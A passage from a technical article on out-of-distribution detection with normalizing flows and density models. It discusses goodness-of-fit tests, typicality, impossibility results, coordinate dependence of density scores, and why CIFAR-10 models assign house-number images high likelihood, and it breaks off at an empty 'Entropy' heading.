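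If OOD inputs have a standard deviation of 1.04 instead, distance from the model's average detects single OOD inputs better than distance from the real average, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.76. Real inputs then lie between the model and the OOD inputs, so distance from the model's average works almost like a one-sided test for large inputs, while distance from the real average also penalizes real inputs that happen to be small. A similar effect may explain why the two-sample test did worse for RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC figures are not enough to confirm this.

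The comparison somewhat favors the two-sample test, because Jiang and colleagues chose each flow's training time based on that test's performance on validation data and found the one-sample test more sensitive to training time. They also evaluated both tests by ranking alone, so the results do not give the false alarm rate at any particular threshold. An operator could not look up a threshold in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov table, because the score is an average over many directions. Overfitting could also affect the comparison of batches with the training images, since the flow may map those images closer to the prior than fresh ones from P.

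An older method, which detects out-of-distribution data by comparison with the prior, has the same weakness as the one-sample test. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) lists as the method's first limitation that the model must capture the distribution of the training data, and adds that its authors knew of no flow that modeled CIFAR-10 satisfactorily without class labels. When Jiang and colleagues ran a simplified version of the method on RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against SVHN was 0.29 with batches of five.

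Another remedy is to fit the prior to the data. *AltUB* (2022), a paper on flows for anomaly detection, fits the prior's mean and standard deviation instead of fixing them at 0 and 1. This reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the latent values of non-anomalous inputs and the distribution they were supposed to follow. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the same step would remove the misfit entirely, because dividing every coordinate by 1.02 gives a standard normal. This step could not correct errors of shape or dependence between coordinates.

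### Using one statistic for both questions

Comparing latent vectors with the prior is still the right way to test whether the flow fits, and physicists use it for this purpose. In *Testable likelihoods for beyond-the-standard model fits*, Beck, Reboud and van Dyk (2023) propose using flows to carry information from low-energy measurements to theories of high-energy physics, partly because a flow gives what they call a "trivial" goodness-of-fit test, based on a chi-squared statistic. They also measure how accurate that statistic is for a learned flow. In *Communicating Likelihoods with Normalising Flows*, Araz, Beck and colleagues (2025) validate learned likelihoods with statistical tests that include a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the joint distribution.

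*Machine Learning Assisted Parameter-Space Searches for Lensed Gravitational Waves* (2025) reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the latent vectors of validation samples. It notes that few practitioners run this test because it is so hard to pass, especially with many dimensions and large samples. The test gave a p-value above 0.05 for 90 percent of the flows trained for that work, compared with the 95 percent expected if every flow were perfect.

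With enough held-out data, a goodness-of-fit test rejects any fitted model. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) makes this point with a normal distribution fitted to draws from a standard normal. The model has the right form, but its estimated mean and standard deviation are always slightly off. Suppose, for simplicity, that the standard deviation is known and the test checks only the mean, at the 5 percent level. The test rejects the model 17 percent of the time when there are as many held-out observations as training observations, and 85 percent of the time when there are a hundred times as many held-out observations.

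The paper's remedy is to test whether the data are compatible with the model within its statistical uncertainty, meaning the spread of fits that other training samples and training runs would have produced. That is a reasonable standard for a scientist who wants to know whether a model is as good as its training data allow. A detector's operator instead needs to know the false alarm rate of the one model in use, and can measure it on held-out data even if the model fails every test of fit.

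*Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari, 2026) uses a single test, based on latent-space statistics, for both goodness-of-fit testing and out-of-distribution detection. It judges a flow by testing whether the p-values of a held-out dataset are uniform, and recalibrates the test statistic to judge a single input.

The uniformity check works because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If the model fits, 5 percent of held-out inputs have a p-value below 0.05, and half have one below 0.5. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the median p-value is about 0.06 when the true standard deviation is 1.02, and about 0.94 when it is 0.98. With 20 held-out inputs, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of uniformity would reject the model in either case more than 99 percent of the time.

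Recalibration removes this evidence of misfit. Once an operator computes p-values from the scores of held-out data, new inputs from P have roughly uniform p-values whether or not the model fits. A p-value of 0.03 then means that about 3 percent of inputs from P score at least as high, which is what a detector needs, but we can't use the uniformity of these p-values to judge the model. The same statistic can therefore serve both purposes only if we use the model's own null distribution to judge fit and one estimated from data to judge inputs.

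Kurscheidt and Vergari recommend recalibrated p-values as an interpretable and flexible score when the flow fits well enough. The condition matters because recalibration does not ensure a useful ranking. If OOD inputs score lower than real ones, as they did in several of the Glow experiments, a detector can have a false alarm rate of exactly 5 percent and still miss almost all of them.

A recalibrated threshold also controls the false alarm rate only for P as a whole. Bomatter and colleagues found that their flow failed to turn large patches of constant background into normal-looking noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs. Photographs with plain backgrounds can therefore get high scores even though they are in-distribution. Suppose that 2 percent of real photographs always score above the threshold for this reason. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent, the operator must set the threshold so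 high that only about 3 percent of the other photographs exceed it, which lets more OOD images pass.

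## Would a perfectly fitting model detect every out-of-distribution input?

Even a perfectly fitting model can miss out-of-distribution inputs. If P_θ = P, a threshold set from the model's samples gives the right false alarm rate, but power still depends on the score and on the out-distribution Q. A score based on the exact density of P does no better than guessing against some out-distributions and worse than guessing against others.

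### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

Zhang and Wischik demonstrate this with two normal distributions. P is N(0, 1), the standard normal, and the model has learned its density exactly. Q is N(0, ε²), which has the same mean but a small standard deviation, ε. The log-density of an input under P is

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2

Since x² averages 1 under P and ε² under Q, the expected log-densities are

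E_P[log p(x)] = −½ log 2π − ½

E_Q[log p(x)] = −½ log 2π − ε²/2

(The paper prints the first term with a plus sign, which does not affect the comparison.) When ε is below 1, OOD inputs have a higher log-density on average than in-distribution ones. With ε = 0.1, the averages are −0.92 and −1.42, and a detector that flags low densities has an AUROC of 0.06. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it flags inputs more than 1.96 from zero, and practically no draws from Q lie that far out. Flagging inputs close to zero would give an AUROC of 0.94, but P alone gives no reason to do so.

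A more general formula comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For a perfect model,

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

In-distribution inputs have an average log-density of −H(P), because their divergence from P is zero. OOD inputs therefore have a higher average whenever KL(Q ‖ P) is smaller than H(P) − H(Q). The example with ε = 0.1 meets this condition, with a divergence of 1.81 nats and an entropy difference of 2.30 nats.

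Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that SVHN scores higher than CIFAR-10 for this reason, since house numbers are simpler images and presumably have lower entropy. They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) bases its theory on their analysis.

OOD inputs can have a higher average log-density even if most of them don't outscore most in-distribution inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. If the OOD average is higher by μ, and the variances of the log-densities of the two sources add up to σ², a random OOD input has a higher density than a random in-distribution one with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². For example, let P be a standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, and let every coordinate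 have a standard deviation of 0.9 under Q. The averages then differ by 292 nats, σ is about 50 nats, and the probability is at least 97 percent.

The typicality test would detect this Q because Q's densities are unusually high, but it fails on other out-distributions, as does every other practical score.

### The impossibility result

Zhang and colleagues prove that a detector using the exact distribution P can still do no better than chance. Let φ(x) be any score computed from a single input. If, with positive probability, an input from P shares its score with other inputs that P could have produced, then there is a distribution Q, different from P, under which φ(x) has exactly the same distribution as under P. Any practical score for images meets this condition, because one number cannot fully describe an image.

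To see why, think of drawing an input from P in two stages. First draw a score t from the null distribution, and then draw an input from among those whose score is t. To construct Q, keep the first stage and alter the second. Among the inputs with score t, pick a set A that has a probability a, strictly between 0 and 1. Multiply the density on A by some λ between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The probability of A, given the score, falls from a to

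λa / (λa + 1 − a) < a

Doing this for a range of scores makes Q different from P. But the scores themselves come from the first stage, which has not changed, so whatever range of scores the detector flags,

Pr(flag x), x ~ Q = Pr(flag x), x ~ P

The left side is the power and the right side is the false alarm rate. They are equal at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The clinic's distance score has this weakness because, on a bell curve, men taller than average have the same distribution of distances from the mean as all men. If a batch of records comes only from the taller half, the detector flags 5 percent of them, the same share as for men in general. A score that rises with height would flag 10 percent of the batch at the same false alarm rate, but would miss almost all women.

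The proof constructs Q to match a given score, so it does not show that any particular Q is undetectable by every score. Combining several scores shrinks the set of undetectable distributions but does not empty it, because the same argument applies to inputs that match on every score. In a related result on learning, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm trained only on data from P can be relied on to approach the best achievable AUROC for every pair of P and Q, and they conclude that one should not expect a universal detector.

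### Moving points along circles of equal density

For the density score, Zhang and colleagues give an example that one can draw on paper. P is the standard normal distribution in two dimensions, so all points on a circle around the origin have the same density. Moving a point along its circle changes the input without changing its score. The paper constructs two out-distributions this way:

- For the two-quadrant distribution, draw a point from P and flip the sign of x₂ if the two coordinates have opposite signs. Every point ends up in the upper right or lower left quadrant.
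- For the diagonal distribution, draw a point from P and move it along its circle to the line x₁ = x₂. It lands at (z, z), where z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

Scatter plots of the three distributions look nothing alike, but samples from all three have the same distribution of log-density under P. A density detector with a perfect model therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 against both out-distributions. But a detector that flags points on the line x₁ = x₂ catches every draw from the diagonal distribution and has no false alarms.

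The typicality test does not help here. Its statistic depends on the input only through the log-density, so if log p(x) has the same distribution under P and Q, the statistic does too, even when it is averaged over a batch. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, suppose someone tosses it 100 times and then rearranges the results so that all the heads come first. The rearranged sequence is exactly as probable under P as the original, so it is just as typical, although hardly anyone would believe it came from tossing a coin.

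Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in claiming that whenever the density score is no better than chance, the typicality statistic is too. The density score can have an AUROC of 0.5 even when the log-densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs are distributed differently. For example, suppose P is the standard normal in 3,072 dimensions, and half of the OOD inputs have a standard deviation of 0.9 in every coordinate and the other half 1.1. The first half have higher densities than nearly all in-distribution inputs, and the second half have lower ones. The density score then has an AUROC of 0.5, and the typicality statistic has one of practically 1.

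They also question why a detector should prefer the typical set to other regions. In the coin example, replacing one member of the typical set with the more probable all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. Small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify choosing the typical set. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the same point about distributions in general. Infinitely many regions contain exactly 95 percent of the probability under P, so even complete knowledge of P does not determine which 5 percent to flag.

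### When errors are unavoidable

The density score fails on the diagonal distribution even though a perfect detector exists. A perfect detector does not always exist, though. Zhang and colleagues state that every test has a positive probability of error if P and Q have overlapping supports. The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its draws can fall, and the paper counts supports as overlapping if an input from Q has a positive probability of landing in the support of P.

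This condition is too weak to rule out a perfect detector. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q always produce 0.5. Every input from Q lies in the support of P, but a detector that flags only 0.5 makes no errors, because P produces that value with probability zero. The paper's diagonal distribution is another counterexample.

The correct condition follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as presented in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Let p and q be the densities of P and Q with respect to a common measure ν, which assigns a size to each set of inputs. The sum P + Q can always serve as ν. If a detector flags the inputs in a region A, its false alarm rate and its miss rate (one minus the power) add up to

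P(A) + Q(not A) = ∫_A p dν + ∫_(not A) q dν ≥ ∫ min(p, q) dν

The inequality holds because p and q are each at least as large as the smaller of the two. A detector that flags x whenever q(x) ≥ p(x) attains the bound. Some error is unavoidable exactly when the last integral is positive, that is, when p and q are both positive on a set of positive size under ν. Fang and colleagues define overlap this way.

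In the point-mass example with ν = P + Q, the value 0.5 has p = 0 and q = 1, and all other values between 0 and 1 have p = 1 and q = 0. The smaller of p and q is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero. The rule Zhang and colleagues propose does hold when both distributions have ordinary densities (probability per unit of length, area or volume) and the support of P is the set where p is positive.

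The table applies the bound to several examples. A detector that guesses has error rates that add up to 1.

| P | Q | AUROC of the density score | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Detector that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.1²) | 0.06 | 0.20 | Flag values between −0.22 and 0.22 |
| Standard normal in two dimensions | Two-quadrant distribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | Flag points whose coordinates have the same sign |
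| Standard normal in two dimensions | Diagonal distribution | 0.50 | 0 | Flag points with x₁ = x₂ |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Flag the value 0.5 |
| Men's heights | Women's heights | 0.83 | 0.34 | Flag heights below 168.2 cm |

Even if the clinic knows both distributions exactly, its two error rates cannot sum to less than 0.34. The best cutoff flags 18 percent of men and misses 16 percent of women, and only information other than height could improve on that. The two zeros in the table depend on exact measurement. If the clinic's software rounded values from the uniform distribution to two decimals, P would produce 0.50 one time in a hundred, and the lowest possible sum would rise to 0.01.

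### Changing the coordinates

Density has a further weakness as a score, which is that it depends on how one records the data. Suppose an invertible function f turns each input x into y = f(x). The density of y is then

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the denominator is the factor by which f stretches space around x. This is the same kind of volume correction that a normalizing flow uses. Converting centimeters to inches divides every height by the same number, so it rescales all densities equally and leaves their ranking alone. A nonlinear function stretches some regions more than others and can change the ranking.

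Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, bring this problem to the attention of physicists who look for signs of unknown particles in collider data. In their simplest example, P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(1, 1). One of the functions they consider is y = e^(−x), which stretches space by a factor of e^(−x). The density of y is therefore proportional to

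e^(−x²/2) · e^x ∝ e^(−(x−1)²/2)

It is highest at x = 1, the center of Q. Another function replaces each input with its percentile under P. In-distribution inputs are then uniform between 0 and 1, so all inputs have the same density and neither the density score nor the typicality statistic can rank them.

| Coordinate | AUROC of the density score | AUROC of the ratio q/p |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.64 | 0.76 |
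| Percentile of x under P | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| e^(−x) | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The ratio of the two densities does not change, because the stretching factor is the same for both and cancels.

Kasieczka and colleagues also trained detectors on a two-dimensional version of the example. They used a normalizing flow and an autoencoder, which scores inputs by how badly it reconstructs them. Both worked reasonably well in the original coordinates and failed after the change to percentiles. After another transformation, tanh(x + 2), they tended to flag in-distribution inputs before OOD ones. A classifier trained to distinguish in-distribution data from a mixture containing 10 percent OOD inputs performed equally well in all three versions.

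Le Lan and Dinh turn such examples into a general argument. Whether something is anomalous should not depend on how one chooses to record it, so with unlimited data a detector ought to give the same answer in any coordinates. Density detectors violate this principle as badly as possible. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals s(x). In one dimension, the new coordinate is

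z(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

Suppose we transform the inputs with an invertible function whose derivative is p(x)/s(x), where p(x) is the original density at x and s(x) is the density we want x to have after the transformation. The new density is p(x) divided by this derivative, which equals s(x). With more dimensions, we can change one coordinate in this way and leave the others alone. An adversary could therefore give any set of inputs the lowest densities.

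Le Lan and Dinh show that fixing the distribution in advance, for instance by requiring the data to follow a standard normal, does not avoid this in two or more dimensions. For any two points, they construct a change of coordinates that exchanges the points' densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It maps the data to a uniform distribution, rotates a small region so that the two points trade places, and then reverses the first map. The rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge. The entropy also stays the same, so the two points exchange their typicality scores too.

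Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but they are concerned that nobody chose pixel values with detection in mind either. Pixel values depend on the camera sensor's response, any processing of the brightness range, and often a reduction in image size. These steps affect which images have low density, so a detector that works on raw pixels assumes that pixel values are suitable coordinates for detection, which its designers seldom state.

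### Inputs outside the support

These constructions assume that p is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support of P stays outside it in any coordinates. Its density is zero and stays zero when divided by any stretching factor, so no change of coordinates can rank it above points inside the support.

Le Lan and Dinh agree that such a point would arguably be an anomaly, but note that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. A positive density can still be negligible, however. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1 and Q uniform between 2 and 3, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both. The density of P at 2 is then about 10^(−2174). To give that point the same density as the middle of P, a change of coordinates would have to squeeze the space around it by a factor of 10^2174 relative to the space around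 0.5. Nobody would do this by accident in one dimension, but factors of that size are easier to reach with images, since squeezing each of 3,072 dimensions about fivefold is enough.

If the supports of P and Q are disjoint, a perfect model of P's density is enough for perfect detection. Every input from Q has p(x) = 0, and an input from P has p(x) > 0 with probability 1, so a detector that flags inputs of zero density catches every input from Q and raises no false alarms. Q's low entropy no longer matters, because KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite and the average log-density of OOD inputs is minus infinity. The impossibility result does not apply to these out-distributions either, because a Q with the same distribution of densities as P must lie where p is positive.

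This guarantee requires the exact density. If P must be learned from samples, disjoint supports are not enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs for all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, even if the amount of training data it needs can depend on the pair. Any training set, however large, is compatible with infinitely many such pairs, and which of the remaining inputs are OOD differs between them.

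Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions, such as a known minimum distance τ between the two supports. The detector can then accept every new input that lies within τ of a training input and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows.

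## Can a model that fits worse detect better?

Yes, and a model that fits almost perfectly can also detect as badly as possible. Statisticians usually measure fit by the average log-density of held-out data, which depends on the model only where P produces inputs. Detection also depends on the density that the model gives to inputs from Q, which neither training nor a test of fit evaluates. An error there may barely reduce the fit, while a large error elsewhere may leave detection unharmed or even improve it.

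### A nearly perfect fit with an AUROC of zero

Zhang and colleagues give an example with a finite number of possible inputs. P is uniform on a million points, and Q is uniform on M other points, which P never produces. The model takes a share ε of the probability away from P's points and divides it evenly among Q's:

P_θ(x) = (1 − ε) / 1,000,000 for each of P's points

P_θ(x) = ε / M for each of Q's points

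Each of Q's points has more probability than each of P's when

ε > M / (1,000,000 + M)

With M = 10,000, the right side is about 0.0099, so moving 1 percent of the probability is enough. The model then assigns a probability of one in a million to each of Q's points and 0.99 in a million to each of P's points. A detector that flags improbable inputs ranks every OOD input as less suspicious than any in-distribution one, so its AUROC is 0. Yet 99 percent of the model's samples are points that P could have produced, and its average held-out log-likelihood is only 0.01 nats below that of the true distribution.

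The smaller Q's support is, the less it costs to spoil detection completely:

| Points in Q's support | Share moved (ε) | Held-out log-likelihood (−13.8155 for the true P) | Held-out points needed to reject the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −13.8255 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −13.8165 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | −13.8156 | about 30,000 |

The last column assumes a tester who already knows which points to check. If the model were right, a share ε of the held-out data would fall on Q's points, but none will. The tester can therefore reject the model when none of n held-out samples falls there. This test would reject a correct model with probability (1 − ε)^n, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/ε. An omnibus test, which does not target specific points, would generally need more data.

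The detector's performance also changes abruptly. With M = 10,000 and ε = 0.0098, P's points are still slightly more probable than Q's, and the AUROC is 1. Raising ε to 0.01 changes the held-out log-likelihood by 0.0002 nats, but the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with images, because far more combinations of pixels give a textured picture than a smooth one. At the extreme, only about 17 million of the roughly 10^7398 possible 32-by-32-pixel images are a single solid color. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they may occupy a much smaller volume.

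In the earlier Glow result, the model assigned a house number about 10^994 times the density of a held-out photograph. If the region of house numbers had 10^1000 times less volume than the region of photographs, the model would still generate a house number only about once in a million samples. In 3,072 dimensions, a region has that much less volume if it is 0.47 times as wide in every direction. The model could therefore assign house numbers far too much density and almost never generate one, and correcting the error would raise the log-density of photographs by only about a millionth of a nat per image.

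Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a related result about training. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of OOD inputs, there is another density that equals the original at every training point and is as high as one likes at the OOD inputs. They construct it by keeping the original density inside tiny balls around the training points and moving the rest of the probability close to the OOD inputs. Maximum likelihood training cannot distinguish the two densities, because both give the training set the same likelihood. A held-out set could, since nearly all fresh inputs would fall outside the balls and have zero density under the new one. The million-point example is more worrying because held-out data hardly help there either.

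### Worse models that detect better

In the million-point example, suppose another model moves 5 percent of the probability to points that neither P nor Q produces. It fits worse than the model that moved 1 percent to Q's points, with a loss of 0.05 nats instead of 0.01. But it detects Q's points perfectly because it gives them a probability of zero.

Li and colleagues use two bell curves to show that even the true distribution can lose to a wrong model. P is N(0, 1), Q is N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1), so μ = 0 is a perfect fit. The misfit, KL(P ‖ P_θ), is μ²/2 and does not depend on the sign of μ, but the AUROC of the density score does:

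| Model mean (μ) | Misfit in nats | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.14 |

Moving the model away from Q makes the detector less likely to flag small inputs, which seldom come from Q. As μ goes to minus infinity, the detector flags only large inputs, which is the best possible rule for this Q, while the misfit grows without limit.

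Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal wrong model in general. If p/q has a finite integral, one can rescale it into a density:

p_θ(x) = (1/C) · p(x)/q(x), where C = ∫ p(x)/q(x) dx

This density ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the highest power at every false alarm rate. For the two bell curves the integral is infinite, which is why the best μ lies at minus infinity. Building such a model requires knowing q, so the formula is not a method for training a detector, but it does show that the best model for detecting a given Q is generally not the best description of P.

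Testing this on images requires a known true density, so Zhang and colleagues used a Glow that others had trained on CIFAR-10 as P. They drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a second, smaller Glow on them, stopping after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) so that the second model would fit poorly. On fresh samples from P, the second model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension and the true density 3.45. The difference is about 676 bits per image, nearly 400 times the misfit in the earlier example of a 2 percent error in 3,072 dimensions.

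Nevertheless, the second model was better at separating the samples from CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density. Both kinds of image had lower densities under the second model than under the true one, but the densities of the faces fell more. The difference is small, comes from a single out-distribution, and concerns only ranking. It refutes the idea that a better fit always means better detection, but it does not show that worse-fitting models usually detect better.

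Other experiments compare trained models with one another, without access to the true density. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the internal features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the held-out log-density of the features fell, but the AUROC for detecting new object classes rose steadily. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA. The flows with the lowest held-out log-density detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point, flows with higher log-density had a lower AUROC.

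Jiang and colleagues compared two Glows trained on CIFAR-10. The small one had 3 flow steps per block and 64 hidden channels, and the large one had 16 steps and 128 channels. The large model generated noticeably better images, but the small one was better at detecting SVHN in batches of ten when the researchers applied their latent-space tests. The researchers saw the same pattern with RealNVP. The two Glows had similar distributions of log-density, so this comparison mainly shows that sample quality doesn't predict detection performance.

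The largest improvement came from training against a known out-distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained one PixelCNN-type model on FashionMNIST in the usual way and another that also learned to lower the density of MNIST digits. Over five runs each, the average held-out log-likelihood fell from −1,550 to −1,562, about 0.02 bits per dimension, while the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.10 to 1.00. But the method requires examples of Q, and the benefit may not extend to other out-distributions. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to give CIFAR-10 high densities and CelebA low ones, the model still gave SVHN images densities similar to those of CIFAR-10.

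### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, asked whether a detector needs a fully trained flow. They trained Glow on five color image datasets for 250 epochs and on four grayscale ones for 100 or 200. They compared each final model with versions saved at epochs 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 150.

Their main score is based on the gradient of a new image's log-density with respect to the model's parameters, rather than on the density itself. This gradient indicates how the model would change if it trained on that image. They expect a familiar image to change it little. They take the log of the squared gradient length in each layer, fit a normal distribution to each layer's values on in-distribution images held out from training, and flag new images whose values are improbable under these distributions.

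The table shows some of the AUROC figures for single images. ImageNet32 is a version of ImageNet with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Training set | OOD images | Partly trained model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 (epoch 10) | 0.92 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.98 (epoch 10) | 0.91 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.99 (epoch 50) | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 (epoch 100) | 0.82 |
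| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.54 (epoch 100) | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.59 (epoch 100) | 0.70 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.89 (epoch 40) | 1.00 |

The partly trained models usually did as well as or better than the fully trained ones, most clearly when the training images were simple. There were exceptions for both single images and batches. With batches of five, the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC against ImageNet32 rose from 0.82 at epoch 50 to 0.95 at the end of training.

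Montazeran and Köthe also tried the ordinary density score on a CIFAR-10 model, using German traffic signs as OOD images. The score's AUROC fell from 0.63 after 50 epochs to 0.55 after full training, which they attribute to a growing overlap between the two sets' log-densities.

The comparison somewhat favors partial training, because each final model is compared with one chosen from ten saved versions, and the chosen epoch differs between training sets and batch sizes. If the epochs were chosen by AUROC, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. An operator without OOD images could not choose the best epoch by AUROC. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a detector improves as long as its model does.

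### Does the true distribution favor house numbers?

Researchers disagree about why flows trained on CIFAR-10 give higher densities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Part of the dispute is whether these high densities match p, the true density of the CIFAR-10 distribution, or are estimation errors.

According to the typicality explanation, p may really be high for house numbers. They would then lie in a dense region with so little volume that samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution almost never fall there. Nalisnick and colleagues originally described the model's typical set, but later authors applied the idea to the data distribution.

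Wang and colleagues support this explanation with a much simpler model. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10, and its density score had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, even lower than the 0.16 of their PixelCNN-type model. They suggest that the reversal may be a general feature of high-dimensional probability and need not mean that deep generative models are badly calibrated.

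But a normal distribution is a poor model of photographs, so its reversal could also come from misfit. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this by fitting a bell curve to data of a different shape. The best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, as it would for two narrow clusters around −1 and 1. Its density is therefore highest at 0, even though 0 is highly atypical of the data.

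Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to estimation error. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, since they would not expect even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include a house number. If so, p is zero at house numbers, and any density a model gives them is a mistake. Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent this mistake, because it penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no density to inputs that P produces, but only slightly for spreading a little probability over inputs that P never produces.

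Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typicality explanation has implausible consequences. If the supports overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a wrong model can detect better than the true one. Both are weak objections. If CIFAR-10 produced a house number once in a million images, then by the bound on error rates given earlier, the unavoidable errors against SVHN would add up to at most one in a million, which no experiment on these datasets could distinguish from zero. And Zhang and colleagues' own Glow experiment produced a wrong model that detected better than the true density.

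### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, because in the earlier coin example, replacing one of its members with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. The typical set is distinctive because its members are almost equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that property.

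One could reply that swapping one sequence out of 10^28 hardly changes the detector, because both sets catch nearly the same share of OOD inputs unless Q often produces one of the two swapped sequences. The typical set is also a practical choice if the tester is worried about a coin with a different bias, because it excludes sequences with too many or too few heads. But that choice depends on an assumption about Q, and a tester worried about rearranged sequences would need another set.

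Li and colleagues make a similar point about the standard normal distribution in many dimensions. The origin is highly atypical in length, but its coordinates average 0, which is typical because the average for a random draw is almost always close to 0. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the typical length, √d, where d is the number of dimensions, but when d is 3,072 the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations from 0. Nalisnick and colleagues' definition uses length in this case because the density depends on it, but the density itself depends on how one records the data.

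The typicality test often works on images, but Zhang and colleagues can explain this too. If a model mistakenly gives OOD images too much density, their log-densities are unusually far from the training average, and a two-sided test detects them. In the million-point example, all of P's points have the same log-probability, so their distance from the average is 0, while Q's points are 0.01 nats away. Switching from the probability score to the typicality statistic therefore raises the AUROC from 0 to 1, even though the true probability of Q's points is zero.

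### Local pixel features

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's architecture. RealNVP and Glow consist largely of coupling layers, which scale and shift some of the pixels based on the others. Larger scales raise the density through the volume correction, but they also enlarge the latent vector, which lowers the density. Large scales therefore produce a net increase only if the shift nearly cancels the pixels it acts on, so in effect each layer has to predict those pixels from the others.

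Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so hidden pixels are easy to predict from visible ones nearby, especially in smooth images. A RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead of alternate pixels, later layers could still reconstruct the hidden half, because earlier layers had encoded information about it in the visible half.

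They then made both shortcuts harder for the flow to use. In a flow trained on FashionMNIST, narrowing the small networks inside the coupling layers lowered the density of MNIST digits and left the density of clothing about the same. In a flow trained on CelebA, the same change improved the ranking, but SVHN images still had slightly higher densities than faces.

Changing the inputs had a greater effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels, the AUROC of the density score rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.06 to almost 1 for CelebA against SVHN. The classifier had already learned to recognize objects from labeled photographs, so part of the improvement comes from that extra information.

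Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same reversal for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using a bound on the log-density. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have no coupling layers, and neither do the PixelCNN and VAE models in which Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal. The broader claim that image models rely on low-level features could still hold for all of them. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures, which it had never trained on, and that its loss failed badly as a score for detecting them.

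This explanation does not directly contradict the other two. It describes how a flow gives house numbers a high density, but does not settle whether their true density is also high.

### Entropy

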